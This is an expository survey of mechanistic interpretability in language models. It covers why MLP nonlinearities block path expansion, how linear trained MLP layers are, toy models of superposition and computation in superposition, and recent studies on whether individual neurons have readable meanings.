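In a deeper model, the output of one activation function becomes part of the input to the next. If a cubic polynomial replaces each activation function, two MLP layers give terms of degree 9, and twelve give terms of degree 3¹², or 531,441.

Freezing the neurons' on-off pattern keeps the degree at one, but the 36,864 neurons in GPT-2 small's 12 layers would have up to 2^36,864 such patterns if they were ReLUs. A change in an early layer can also switch neurons on or off in every later layer, so the region in which a frozen map stays valid tends to shrink with depth. Even with the pattern frozen for one text, treating each MLP layer as a single block gives 26 routes per layer (13 through attention, each then going through the MLP or around it), or about 10¹⁷ paths over 12 layers.

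The last MLP layer still has a simple, direct link to the logits. Neurons in earlier layers have a direct link too, but they also affect the logits through every later activation function, so the direct link may be a small part of their effect.

### Why freezing attention left more to read

The softmax is nonlinear too, and freezing it also gives a map that holds for one text. A frozen attention layer is a sum of fixed token-to-token tables, one per head, each scaled by attention weights that depend on the text. A frozen MLP layer has the same mathematical form, with one table per neuron, each scaled by a number that depends on the text. The table for a neuron combines its row of W₁ W_E with its column of W_U W₂.

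A frozen attention weight is easier to interpret than a frozen neuron activation because it refers to a position in the text. A reader can see that a head at "K" was attending to "Israel" without knowing anything else about the head. Knowing that neuron 1,742 was on helps only a reader who already knows what that neuron responds to. There are also far more neurons than heads. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons and 12 heads per layer. A head's table can often be summarised in a word, such as "copying", but a neuron's table is only one of thousands that are added together.

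The advantage of attention is one of degree, because frozen attention patterns still hide the competition between tokens.

Layer normalization is a milder case. It divides each position's vector by a measure of its spread, which depends on all the paths together. But this divisor is a single number per position, so it scales every path equally and keeps their proportions. Cirrincione proves that, under mild conditions, layer normalization also preserves the number of independent directions along which the token vectors differ. The scaling can still affect whether a neuron turns on. If the divisor doubles, the two inputs of 0.8 become 0.4 each, and the neuron stays off.

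### How nonlinear trained MLP layers are

If a trained MLP layer were nearly linear on ordinary text, a researcher could replace it with a matrix and continue the expansion through it. Several studies have tried this, and how well it works varies widely between models and between layers of the same model.

Whipp recorded the inputs and outputs of all 12 MLP layers in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160m and llama-160m, and computed the linear map that best predicted each layer's outputs from its inputs. The share of output variance that this map explained ranged from 0.22 to over 0.99. In GPT-2 small, it was 0.996 in the third layer and 0.22 in the ninth. Pythia-160m has the same width, depth and activation function, but its share varies across layers in a very different pattern, so the architecture alone doesn't determine how linear a layer becomes. The patterns barely changed when Whipp switched from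 Wikipedia text to *Moby-Dick* or a book of mathematical puzzles.

A good fit does not mean that the model can do without the nonlinearity. Whipp also put each linear map into the running model and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between:

| Model | MLP layer | Variance explained by the linear map | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
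| GPT-2 small | 1st | 0.79 | 2.6 |
| GPT-2 small | 2nd | 0.95 | 1.1 |
| GPT-2 small | 11th | 0.67 | 5.5 |
| Pythia-160m | 1st | 0.92 | 52 |
| Pythia-160m | 2nd | 0.45 | 63 |
| Pythia-160m | 11th | 0.86 | 12 |
| llama-160m | 1st | 0.96 | 76 |
| llama-160m | 2nd | 0.47 | 19 |
| llama-160m | 11th | 0.56 | 8.8 |

The first layer of llama-160m is 96% linear by this measure, but replacing it with a linear map ruins the model, whose normal perplexity is about 41. One reason is that a few output directions with very large values can dominate the variance. In GPT-2's third layer, which scored 0.996, the linear map explained only 16% of the variance of the median output dimension. Early layers also feed every later layer, so small errors there can grow.

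Conversely, a linear map can fit a layer poorly even when replacing that layer raises perplexity only modestly. In two layers of TinyLlama, a gated model with 1.1 billion parameters, linear maps explained only 4% to 7% of the variance, but replacing a layer with a simple substitute raised perplexity by 3 to 5 points from a base of about 20.

In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) directly measured the loss from replacing MLP layers with linear maps in six models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. In GPT-2 Large, replacing any single layer raised perplexity by at most 3.7%. In Pythia-2.8B, the smallest increase from replacing one layer was 1.9%, while replacing the first layer raised perplexity by 513%.

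Path expansion would need many layers to be linear at once, which raises perplexity much more than making a single layer linear. In GPT-2 Medium, replacing any one of the twelve layers from the fifth to the sixteenth with a linear map raised perplexity by no more than about 2.5%. If those increases simply compounded, replacing all twelve would raise perplexity by about 35%. It actually rose by 246%, and further training reduced the increase to 72%. Each linear map was fitted to the inputs its layer normally receives, so it probably works less well once the layers before it have changed.

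Balogh also replaced only the four middle MLP layers and retrained the model, which ended up with lower perplexity than the original. In a control experiment, the same amount of ordinary training improved the intact model slightly more (14.8% against 13.5%), which weakens the paper's conclusion that the replaced layers had been harmful. Only a version that could still use the original MLP layers part of the time beat the control.

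The averages also don't show how much the nonlinearity's importance varies between tokens. Halfway through GPT-2 Medium, a linear replacement raised the loss by only 0.003 for the median token, but by at least 0.45 for the worst-affected 5%. Balogh could not predict these cases from the token itself. A list of tokens that needed the nonlinearity in one set of Wikipedia articles was nearly useless for another set. Whether a token needs the nonlinearity depends on context, as it would if the neurons were detecting combinations like "very good".

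*On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* (2026) reports a similar spread for whole layers, including attention. Linear maps had a relative error of 0.18 in the easiest cases and 0.62 in the hardest, where a small MLP did only a little better, at 0.57.

### Reading a neuron without expanding it

Because the activation function is nonlinear, a researcher cannot divide a neuron's output among the paths that feed it. That division matters only if the explanation is built from paths. The "very good" neuron is easy to understand without it. Its input table shows that "very" and "good" each raise its input, its bias shows that one of the words alone is not enough to activate it, and its output column shows that it makes "stay" more likely.

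For MLP layers, Elhage and colleagues propose following earlier work on image-recognition networks by finding out what each neuron represents, how the model computes it, and how later parts of the model use it. The activation function then becomes a threshold in the description of each neuron, and the expansion stops at the neuron's input and starts again from its output. The modular addition network shows that researchers can sometimes find a network's algorithm even when it uses ReLUs.

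Depth would also be less of a problem. In a model with GPT-2 small's dimensions, the direct connections between two MLP layers form a table of 3,072 by 3,072 numbers. Twelve layers have 66 such pairs, which makes about 620 million numbers, not counting the connections through attention heads. That is a lot to read, but both ends of every connection would have a known meaning, as the tokens did in the attention-only tables.

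All of this depends on the neurons having meanings that a person can state. Elhage and colleagues had reason to expect this, because an activation function treats each neuron separately, which should encourage the model to line up its features with neurons, and because an MLP layer has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. But they struggled even to form hypotheses about most neurons. The exceptions were about 5% of the way through the model, where neurons often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings.

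## What superposition is and why MLP layers make it matter

Superposition, in which features share dimensions, is the usual explanation for uninterpretable neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues tested whether training produces this sharing. They used very small networks and made up the features, so they could see exactly which dimensions each feature used.

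### Five features in two dimensions

Their main model takes a list x of n feature values, compresses it into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to restore the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature in the m-dimensional space. To reconstruct a feature, the model takes the dot product of h with that feature's column, adds a bias from b, and applies the ReLU. A feature is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on features the researchers marked as important.

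With five equally important features, two dimensions, and each feature on 5% of the time, the best solution was a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart and the others 144° apart. If every direction has length 1, neighbours overlap by cos 72° = 0.31 and the others by cos 144° = −0.81. The outputs for features at full strength follow from these two numbers:

| Features on | Scores for features 1 to 5 | After the ReLU | With longer directions, a bias and the ReLU |
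|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 1, 0.31, 0, 0, 0.31 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31, 1.31, −0.50, −1.62, −0.50 | 1.31, 1.31, 0, 0, 0 | 1.45, 1.45, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50, −0.50 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, 0, 0 | 0, 0.45, 0, 0, 0 |
| All five | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

When only feature 1 is on, the ReLU removes the two scores of −0.81, but the two scores of 0.31 remain. A bias of −0.31 would remove them too, but it would also cut the correct output from 1 to 0.69. Trained models offset this loss with longer directions. In the last column, the squared length is 1.45 and the bias is −0.45, which gives the correct output for a feature at full strength. However, a feature at 0.5 comes out as 0.28, and any feature below 0.31 comes out as 0.

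The errors are worse when more than one feature is on. With features 1 and 3 on, the model in the last column misses both and outputs feature 2, which is absent. With all five on equally, the directions cancel, so h is zero, just as it is for an empty input.

### Why only sparse features can afford to overlap

If each of the five features is on 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are on in 2.3% of inputs. At 50%, that rises to 81%. In a version of the experiment where the features differed in importance, how the model stored them depended on how often they were on. When the features were dense, it gave the two most important ones a dimension each and did not store the other three. When each was on 20% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 10% it stored all five as a pentagon.

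*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, shows the tradeoff in the smallest case, two features in one dimension, each equal to 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. Storing the first as +1 and the second as −1 gives h = x₁ − x₂. ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h) then recover both features unless both are on, in which case they cancel and each is wrong by 1, so the expected squared error is 2p². Storing only one feature and always guessing zero for the other gives an expected squared error of p. Sharing the dimension therefore gives a lower error whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.05, the error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 without.

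Sharing dimensions reduces error only because of the ReLU. Without it, negative overlaps count as errors too, and the pentagon's squared overlaps add up to 7.5 times one feature's variance. Dropping three of the five features gives an error of only 3 times that variance. So the linear version of the model always kept the m most important features and dropped the rest, however sparse they were. The activation function that blocks path expansion therefore also makes superposition worthwhile in this model.

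The number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with its dimension, and the tighter limit is on how many features can be on at once. According to Shi and colleagues, the width needed to read every feature with one fixed linear map grows roughly with the square of the number of features on at once, but only with the logarithm of the total number of features.

### Superposition, polysemantic neurons and spread-out computation

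People often use "superposition" for anything that makes neurons hard to read, which runs together three different things.

Superposition concerns directions and doesn't require neurons. The residual stream can hold more features than it has dimensions, but calling one of those dimensions polysemantic makes little sense because they have no fixed roles. If an MLP layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to several features.

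Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose two neurons store one feature each, and we rotate the two feature directions by 45°. Both neurons now respond to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular, so rotating them back restores one feature per neuron.

A computation can also be spread over several neurons without either of the other two. Computing an absolute value takes two ReLU neurons, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Elhage and colleagues trained a network with six neurons to do this for three features, and it learned to use a separate pair of neurons for each. The modular addition network is a larger example, in which hundreds of neurons compute with only five frequencies. Superposition can also occur without this spreading, as when two features share a single dimension.

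### Computing with shared neurons

The pentagon model only stores features and reads them back, whereas an MLP layer computes new ones. To test whether a network could compute with shared neurons, Elhage and colleagues trained one with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. If each feature had needed its own pair of neurons, the network could have handled only 20. When the features were dense, each neuron served one feature. At 3% density, a few neurons served many of the less important features, and at 0.1% every neuron was highly polysemantic.

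The team traced how some of the sharing worked. A neuron might read feature A with a weight of 2 and feature B with a weight of −½, then write to their outputs with weights of ½ and 2. If A is 0 and B is −1, the neuron's value is ½. It correctly adds 1 to B's output and adds only 0.25 to A's. If A is 1 and B is 0, the neuron's value is 2. It correctly adds 1 to A's output but wrongly adds 4 to B's. A second neuron strongly suppresses B's output in this situation, and the final ReLU turns the resulting negative number into zero, so neither neuron can be understood without the other.

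Later attempts to train such networks have had mixed results. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) re-examined a model that seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. The model's design accidentally mixed the inputs into the target outputs, and its advantage disappeared when they removed this mixing.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, then trained a version without the mixing. Under the usual squared error, it learned only 50 of the 100 functions. Under the fourth power of the error, which punishes large mistakes more heavily, it learned all 100 about equally well. Each feature activated its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belonged to the sets of 10 to 12 features. When the researchers moved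 one feature's activations onto another feature's equally sized set of neurons, the output switched to the second feature every time.

Given the list of which neurons belong to which feature, three numbers describe nearly all of this network. Its loss under that description is 1.13 times the original, compared with 28 times when half the features are ignored. So shared neurons can still have a simple explanation, at least when the features are known. A shortage of neurons also doesn't guarantee sharing, since the outcome here depended on the choice between two losses, neither of which is used to train language models.

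### How many functions a layer can compute

Theorists have mostly studied a simpler function, the logical AND of two features, which is on when both are on. The obvious design uses one neuron per pair, or about 500,000 neurons for 1,000 features. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) describes a design that needs fewer neurons. Each neuron reads a random subset of the features and turns on when at least two of them are on. Averaging the neurons whose subsets contain both A and B shows whether both features are on. If both are on, all of those neurons are on. If only A is on, a neuron in the group turns on only when its subset contains another active feature, which is rare when features are sparse.

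In theory, the number of neurons needed grows far more slowly than the number of pairs, but the guarantee applies only to extremely large layers. When every input feature has its own dimension, the bound grows with the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of features. Shi and colleagues calculate that the bound is about 25 billion neurons for a million features, which form 500 billion pairs. For 1,000 features, the same formula gives 97 million neurons, far more than one per pair.

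Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved the first lower bounds. They consider a network design that must be able to compute any ordered list of F pairwise ANDs, depending on its weights. The argument, in its simplest form, counts the possibilities:

1. Specifying one such list takes about F log F bits, because there are so many possible lists.
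2. The weights have to contain this information.
3. A few n by n weight matrices, with a fixed number of bits per weight, hold about n² bits.
4. So n² must be at least about F log F, and n at least about √(F log F).

A layer of n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n functions. One construction computes F functions with about √F × log F neurons, close to the minimum, for inputs with at most two features on. Representing F features takes only about log F dimensions, so a layer can store exponentially more features than it can compute.

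For a layer of 3,072 neurons, n²/log n is around 800,000, ignoring constant factors. This limits how many functions a researcher would have to find in one layer, but it still allows hundreds per neuron. The limit applies to designs that can handle any list. A single fixed task can need fewer neurons, which is why the construction for all pairs at once can use fewer than the lower bound seems to allow.

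These results are about what weights can do, and finding a function in a layer does not prove that the model uses it. Shi and colleagues point out that the right linear map can already recover every pairwise AND from an untrained MLP layer with suitable random weights.

### Why the early successes escaped the problem

The narrow toy tasks required few features, so their models had less need to overlap them. Indirect object identification was studied in a general language model, but on a narrow set of sentences that may avoid most of the overlap. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy model to store 20 features in 10 dimensions, in two groups of 10 that always appeared together. The directions within each group came out nearly perpendicular, so nearly all the overlap was between groups. If language models arrange features the same way, similar sentences would mostly activate features that don't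 interfere with one another. Elhage and colleagues warn that an explanation based on such a narrow set of inputs would not cover the full range.

The attention-only models trained on web text had no such protection, but path expansion never had to separate the overlapping directions. In the pentagon model, W is hard to read because each of its two rows mixes all five features and rotating the pentagon changes the entries. WᵀW is easy to read because each row and column belongs to a known feature, so an overlap is just an entry such as 0.31. The bigram table W_U W_E has the same form, so an overlap there only adds an unwanted number (a simple case of an interference weight) to the entry for two known tokens.

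With an MLP layer, the multiplication has to stop at the neurons, which have no labels. Elhage and colleagues note that weights usually make sense only when they connect features a person can understand. In Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's network, a single active neuron narrows the possibilities to about 11 features, and the other neurons in the set are needed to identify the right one. The two researchers knew the features in advance, but a researcher studying a language model has to discover both the features and the sets of neurons that represent them.

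### Other causes of polysemantic neurons

Elhage and colleagues supported their theory mainly with evidence of polysemantic neurons in real networks. But such neurons can arise without a shortage of dimensions, and as of 2026 researchers disagree about how polysemantic real models are.

One cause is chance. Lecomte and colleagues show in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that random starting weights can make one neuron the best match for two unrelated features, and that training then strengthens both links. *Incidental polysemanticity*, an earlier report on this work, estimates how often this happens. With 1,000 features and 4,000 neurons, there are about 500,000 pairs of features, each with a 1 in 4,000 chance of starting on the same neuron, which gives about 125 collisions. In roughly half of them, the two features have opposite signs, so they can share the neuron permanently. Such collisions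 become rare only when the number of neurons approaches the square of the number of features.

The toy model behind this estimate never had two features on at once, so sharing had no downside. A commenter predicted that the effect would shrink or vanish if features sometimes appeared together. The researchers agreed that this needed testing, but replied that most unrelated features rarely appear together. Whether the example counts as superposition also depends on the definition. It would under some geometric definitions because the two features overlap, even though the layer has plenty of spare neurons.

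A second cause is that the best way to compute something may use combinations that look unnatural to a person. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of multiplying two numbers, using the identity

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

A small ReLU network can approximate the two squares with neurons that respond to x + y or x − y. Each of these neurons responds to both x and y when they are tested separately, even though the problem has only two dimensions and nothing is in superposition. The post concedes that such cases don't explain neurons that respond strongly to clearly unrelated things, and that superposition probably causes a substantial share of polysemanticity.

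The choice of test inputs can also mislead researchers. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that studies of polysemantic neurons have overlooked whether the inputs share a word form. A neuron that responds to both river banks and savings banks may be detecting only the word "bank".

Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model, according to Shi and colleagues. The best argument for superposition may be one that doesn't rely on neurons, which is that language models know about people whose names make up less than one in a million tokens, and there must be a great many features that rare. Giving each feature its own neuron would take a lot of computation in an ordinary MLP layer, which computes every neuron for every token. Elhage and colleagues therefore predicted less superposition in models that divide their neurons among experts and run only a few experts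 at a time, as DeepSeek-V4 does. Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this prediction.

The Alignment Forum post notes that attention heads also seem to be polysemantic, and that most of its points about superposition apply to them too. But even a polysemantic head has an attention pattern that shows which tokens it attends to, and a neuron has no such pattern.

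## Can individual neurons be read? The evidence from 2020 to 2026

By about 2023, many interpretability researchers had given up on reading language models neuron by neuron and switched to learned features, which a second network extracts from the model. In 2026, several groups returned to neurons and reported that most have a meaning a person can state. The newer studies use different models and tests, so their numbers don't directly contradict the older ones.

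### The older case

The most famous polysemantic neuron, which responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars, belonged to an image-recognition network. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that almost no neuron was easy to interpret in the last layer of InceptionV1, the image network that early researchers studied most.

Most neurons in language models were hard to interpret. In 2023, a team at OpenAI used one language model to explain the neurons of another and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure. The same year, Anthropic researchers scored neurons in a one-layer language model on a rubric that went up to 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

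*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) showed in more detail what such neurons do. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues trained sparse probes, which are simple classifiers that use at most k neurons to predict whether a text has some property. When k is 1, the probe finds the single neuron that best matches the property. They tested over 100 properties in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

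Some of the properties were compound words such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. The probes found many neurons that responded to one compound but not to phrases containing only one of its words. On ordinary text, however, the same neurons fired for a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

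The model could still tell the phrases apart by combining neurons. Three neurons in one layer all fired for "social security", though each could fire more strongly for something else. Their other triggers mostly differed, so the sum of the three was almost always higher for "social security" than for anything else. Two-token phrases are well suited to sharing neurons because only one can end at any given token. Gurnee and colleagues believed this was the first example of superposition among neurons in a real language model.

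They also found neurons that seemed to have a single meaning, mostly in the middle layers. One responded to French text and another to Go code. Ablating a French neuron in the 70-million-parameter model raised the loss on French text by 8% and barely changed the loss on other text. In the largest model, ablating a French neuron raised the loss on French text by only 0.2%.

Proving that a neuron has only one meaning is much harder than finding a second meaning, because a random sample of text would probably miss any trigger that is rare enough. The French neuron also fired on French names in other languages.

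### Small circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked how many neurons a model needs for one behaviour. They gave Llama 3.1 8B the start of a sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars", and measured its preference for "have" over "has". They scored every neuron's contribution, kept the highest-scoring ones and fixed all the others at their average values. Of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons, about 100 were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 reproduced the model's preference almost perfectly.

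Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse, partly because they measured the MLP layer's output after W₂, whose values are dimensions of the residual stream and have no fixed role. Measuring the neurons before W₂ made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

The other improvement was in how the team scored neurons. For each text, they froze the model's nonlinear parts, much as Golden did, and calculated each neuron's effect on the output. Golden's method gives all the credit for a gated neuron's product to one of its two factors, whereas Arora and colleagues split the credit equally. The equal split is a convention, but it affects only which neurons they select, because they test the selection in the original model. With this scoring, circuits of neurons were as small as circuits of learned features.

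They also traced how the model's chat version answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The method returned 257 neurons, from which the researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, with labels such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. Changing the strength of the "state" group did not change the top answer, but changing any of the other five could. Adjusting one particular "say a capital" neuron alone switched the answer from the capital to the state in most of a set of 50 such questions.

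These results show that individual neurons can have large and sensible effects. They are weaker evidence about how readable a typical neuron is, because the team chose the 23 neurons for their descriptions. Some of the neurons also fit their groups only loosely. The "Dallas" group includes a neuron that responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group has the description "words ending in 'un'".

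The verb task is also narrow. Fixing the other neurons at their averages preserves whatever the test sentences have in common, so the 100 neurons explain how the model chooses between two verb forms, not how it processes the whole sentence. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, the team also needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness.

### Neurons with one main job

Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, makes a much broader claim. A gated neuron can take positive or negative values, and Cammarata treats these as two separate poles, each of which may have its own meaning. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with minor related ones, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

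In this account, many neurons look polysemantic because what they detect expanded during training, a process Cammarata calls recursive generalization. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The combination might seem arbitrary to anyone who saw only the finished neuron. The features sharing such a neuron are related by a chain of steps, whereas superposition groups features simply because they don't interfere.

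Cammarata also reinterprets the evidence from image networks. In one well-known circuit, a car feature seemed to be stored across a set of dog neurons for later use, but no later neuron uses that combination. Cammarata blames InceptionV1's design for its hard-to-interpret neurons. Later improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, made 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret.

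Cammarata then trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest networks covered broader categories, such as cars in general, while larger networks had separate neurons for specific kinds of car. If a shortage of neurons caused polysemanticity, the smallest networks should instead have had the most polysemantic neurons. This is better evidence against superposition than the 90% estimate because the experiment varied the supposed cause, the shortage of neurons. However, these networks were image classifiers, which need to represent far fewer rare things than language models do.

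Evidence from another image network is less favorable to reading individual neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) compares AlexNet's neurons with its principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. The components gave more complete and more understandable explanations. AlexNet dates from 2012, so Cammarata's point about old architectures may apply to it too.

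In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the essay's technical companion, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. At each token and in each layer, they kept the most active 7.8% of neurons in the selected experts and set the rest to zero. The loss rose by 2.9%. In a model with a loss of 2.0, that would raise perplexity by about 6%.

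Tigges and colleagues investigated what a neuron does by tracing which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output. They then grouped its firings into modes that involve similar circuits. Most neurons had a single mode, or one whose effect on the model far outweighed that of the others. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

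AI agents then experimented on neurons and wrote a description of each. The team tested the descriptions in three ways:

- **Detection.** Using only the description, another model judged whether a neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** A model predicted the neuron's value at each token, and the team used these predictions in place of the real values. This recovered 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the most that such a replacement could restore. The result covers only strong activations.
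- **Writing new text.** From the descriptions, a model wrote passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% figure is less impressive than it sounds because random text is easy to rule out. A judge who knows only that a neuron has something to do with Colorado can reject a passage about cooking without knowing whether the neuron fires for Denver, skiing or Utah. Simulation is a harder test because the predictions have to be about right at every token. The new passages show that a description captures something that makes the neuron fire, but the description could omit other triggers.

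### What a neuron writes

Most of this work starts from the text that makes a neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked mainly at what the neuron then adds to the residual stream, which is always a multiple of one fixed vector, the neuron's column of W₂.

In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, one neuron fires for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for another about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", which is part of the answer, though the neuron looks polysemantic if judged by topic. An automated description of what activates it doesn't mention John.

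Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. A researcher tracing circuits can therefore describe a neuron's output once instead of separately for every layer that uses it.

Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, so no single neuron stored the fact. But the neurons involved generally stood for concepts related to it. Shone and Dunlap conclude that a fact can be spread across many neurons and still be readable.

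Their readings rely on the J-lens, a tool that translates vectors inside the model into words. It averages, over many token positions, how small changes at one layer affect later computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions add enough noise to corrupt the average, and offer an improved version of the lens. Some of the words the original lens assigns to neurons are therefore probably wrong.

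A practical test avoids some of this uncertainty. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by their apparent meaning and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods for steering, which means pushing a model's behaviour in a chosen direction. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models. These results would be unlikely if the neurons' labels were mostly wrong.

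### What counts as one job

Researchers mean several things when they say that a neuron has one meaning. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) lists five criteria in current use and points out that the same unit can pass one and fail another. The "John" neuron shows how:

| Criterion | Does the "John" neuron pass? |
|---|---|
| It fires on a coherent set of inputs | No, if grouped by topic; yes, if grouped by whether "John" fits the answer |
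| It reliably detects one concept | Two examples can't settle this |
| It has a short description | Yes, "adds John" |
| It plays one causal role | Yes, in both examples |
| It cannot be split into smaller parts | No, if the two topics count as parts |

Gurnee and colleagues judged neurons mainly by their inputs, and Shone and Dunlap by their outputs, so both groups can be right about the same neuron. The "1% or fewer" figure counts cases in which a neuron fires, so it isn't the share of polysemantic neurons.

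The jump from 1.7% to 90% partly reflects a looser standard. Cammarata counts related offshoots as part of one job and says the percentage depends on what one is willing to call "one thing". It is not obvious whether "iy" and "do it yourself" are one thing. The longer the chains of association a rater accepts, the fewer neurons can fail, and someone who has watched a neuron grow will find such chains more easily than someone who hasn't. Cammarata replies that the exact score matters little and that the important question is why things share a neuron.

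The offshoots still matter to a researcher tracing a circuit, whatever their origin. When this neuron fires, the researcher has to work out whether the text contained "iy" or "do it yourself". Knowing how the two are related makes the neuron easier to describe, but doesn't show which one occurred.

### Weak activations and the choice of text

The new descriptions work best for strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect when their values are in the top or bottom 3% of their activation range, which are also the values the descriptions predict best. Cammarata's estimate also improves when only strong activations are judged, with about 97% of poles in small samples found not to be arbitrary mixtures. Weak activations tend to reflect more distant associations. For instance, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

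A neuron's strongest activations can mislead. The neuron in the 2023 study that responded to "prime factors" also responded to many other phrases, but in a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations came from German words beginning with "Schönhe". A researcher who looked only at those would have called it a neuron for German words and missed nearly everything else it responded to. The "social security" neurons are even harder to interpret this way, because the model detected the phrase from activations that were not the strongest for any of the three neurons.

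Setting weak activations to zero is a fair test of how much a model relies on them. If the model identified most things by adding up many weak responses, removing 92.2% of them should have raised the loss by far more than 2.9%. But the remaining activations could still include shared ones, and a small average increase can hide large effects on particular tokens, as Balogh found when replacing MLP layers with linear maps.

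In the LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that the texts behind Goodfire's results matter a great deal, because interpretability is most useful for anticipating behaviour in unfamiliar situations. The post suggests testing on gibberish, new patterns that the model must learn from the prompt, the system prompts that companies write for their models, and attempts to bypass safety training. A neuron with one clear job in ordinary documents could have a different one in such texts.

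In earlier work, too, a neuron's explanation could change with the dataset. Cammarata and Tigges and colleagues have partly answered this objection by studying how neurons interact, which depends less on a passage's topic. Only tests on unusual text can resolve the rest of the objection.

### A smaller share, but more neurons

The 92.2% figure comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), another LessWrong post, extends the test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measures how many neurons each model needs at each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%.

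In all four families of dense models, meaning those without separate experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needed still rose about twentyfold:

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
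| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

According to the post, the original figure of 7.8% is also too low because it excludes the shared expert, which runs on every token in the model that Goodfire tested. Tigges and colleagues left this expert untouched, and with its neurons included, their method keeps about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the active neurons together reduces the share needed to 12%.

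Neurons in a mixture of experts may also look selective because the router has already sorted the tokens. In two such models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups with groups from a standard clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective. A description that depends on the router's sorting can still be correct, since the router is part of the model, but a clean result for expert neurons may not carry over to dense models. No one has yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

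None of this directly tests whether each neuron has a single function, because a model could use 286,000 neurons at a token even if every one were perfectly readable. inneratom-ai has planned a separate labelling study to test the 90% estimate.

### Superposition in the residual stream only

Language models may use superposition even if most of their neurons are readable. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests that in a typical model that is well trained and close to full capacity, the residual stream compresses features by letting them overlap, but the MLP neurons don't.

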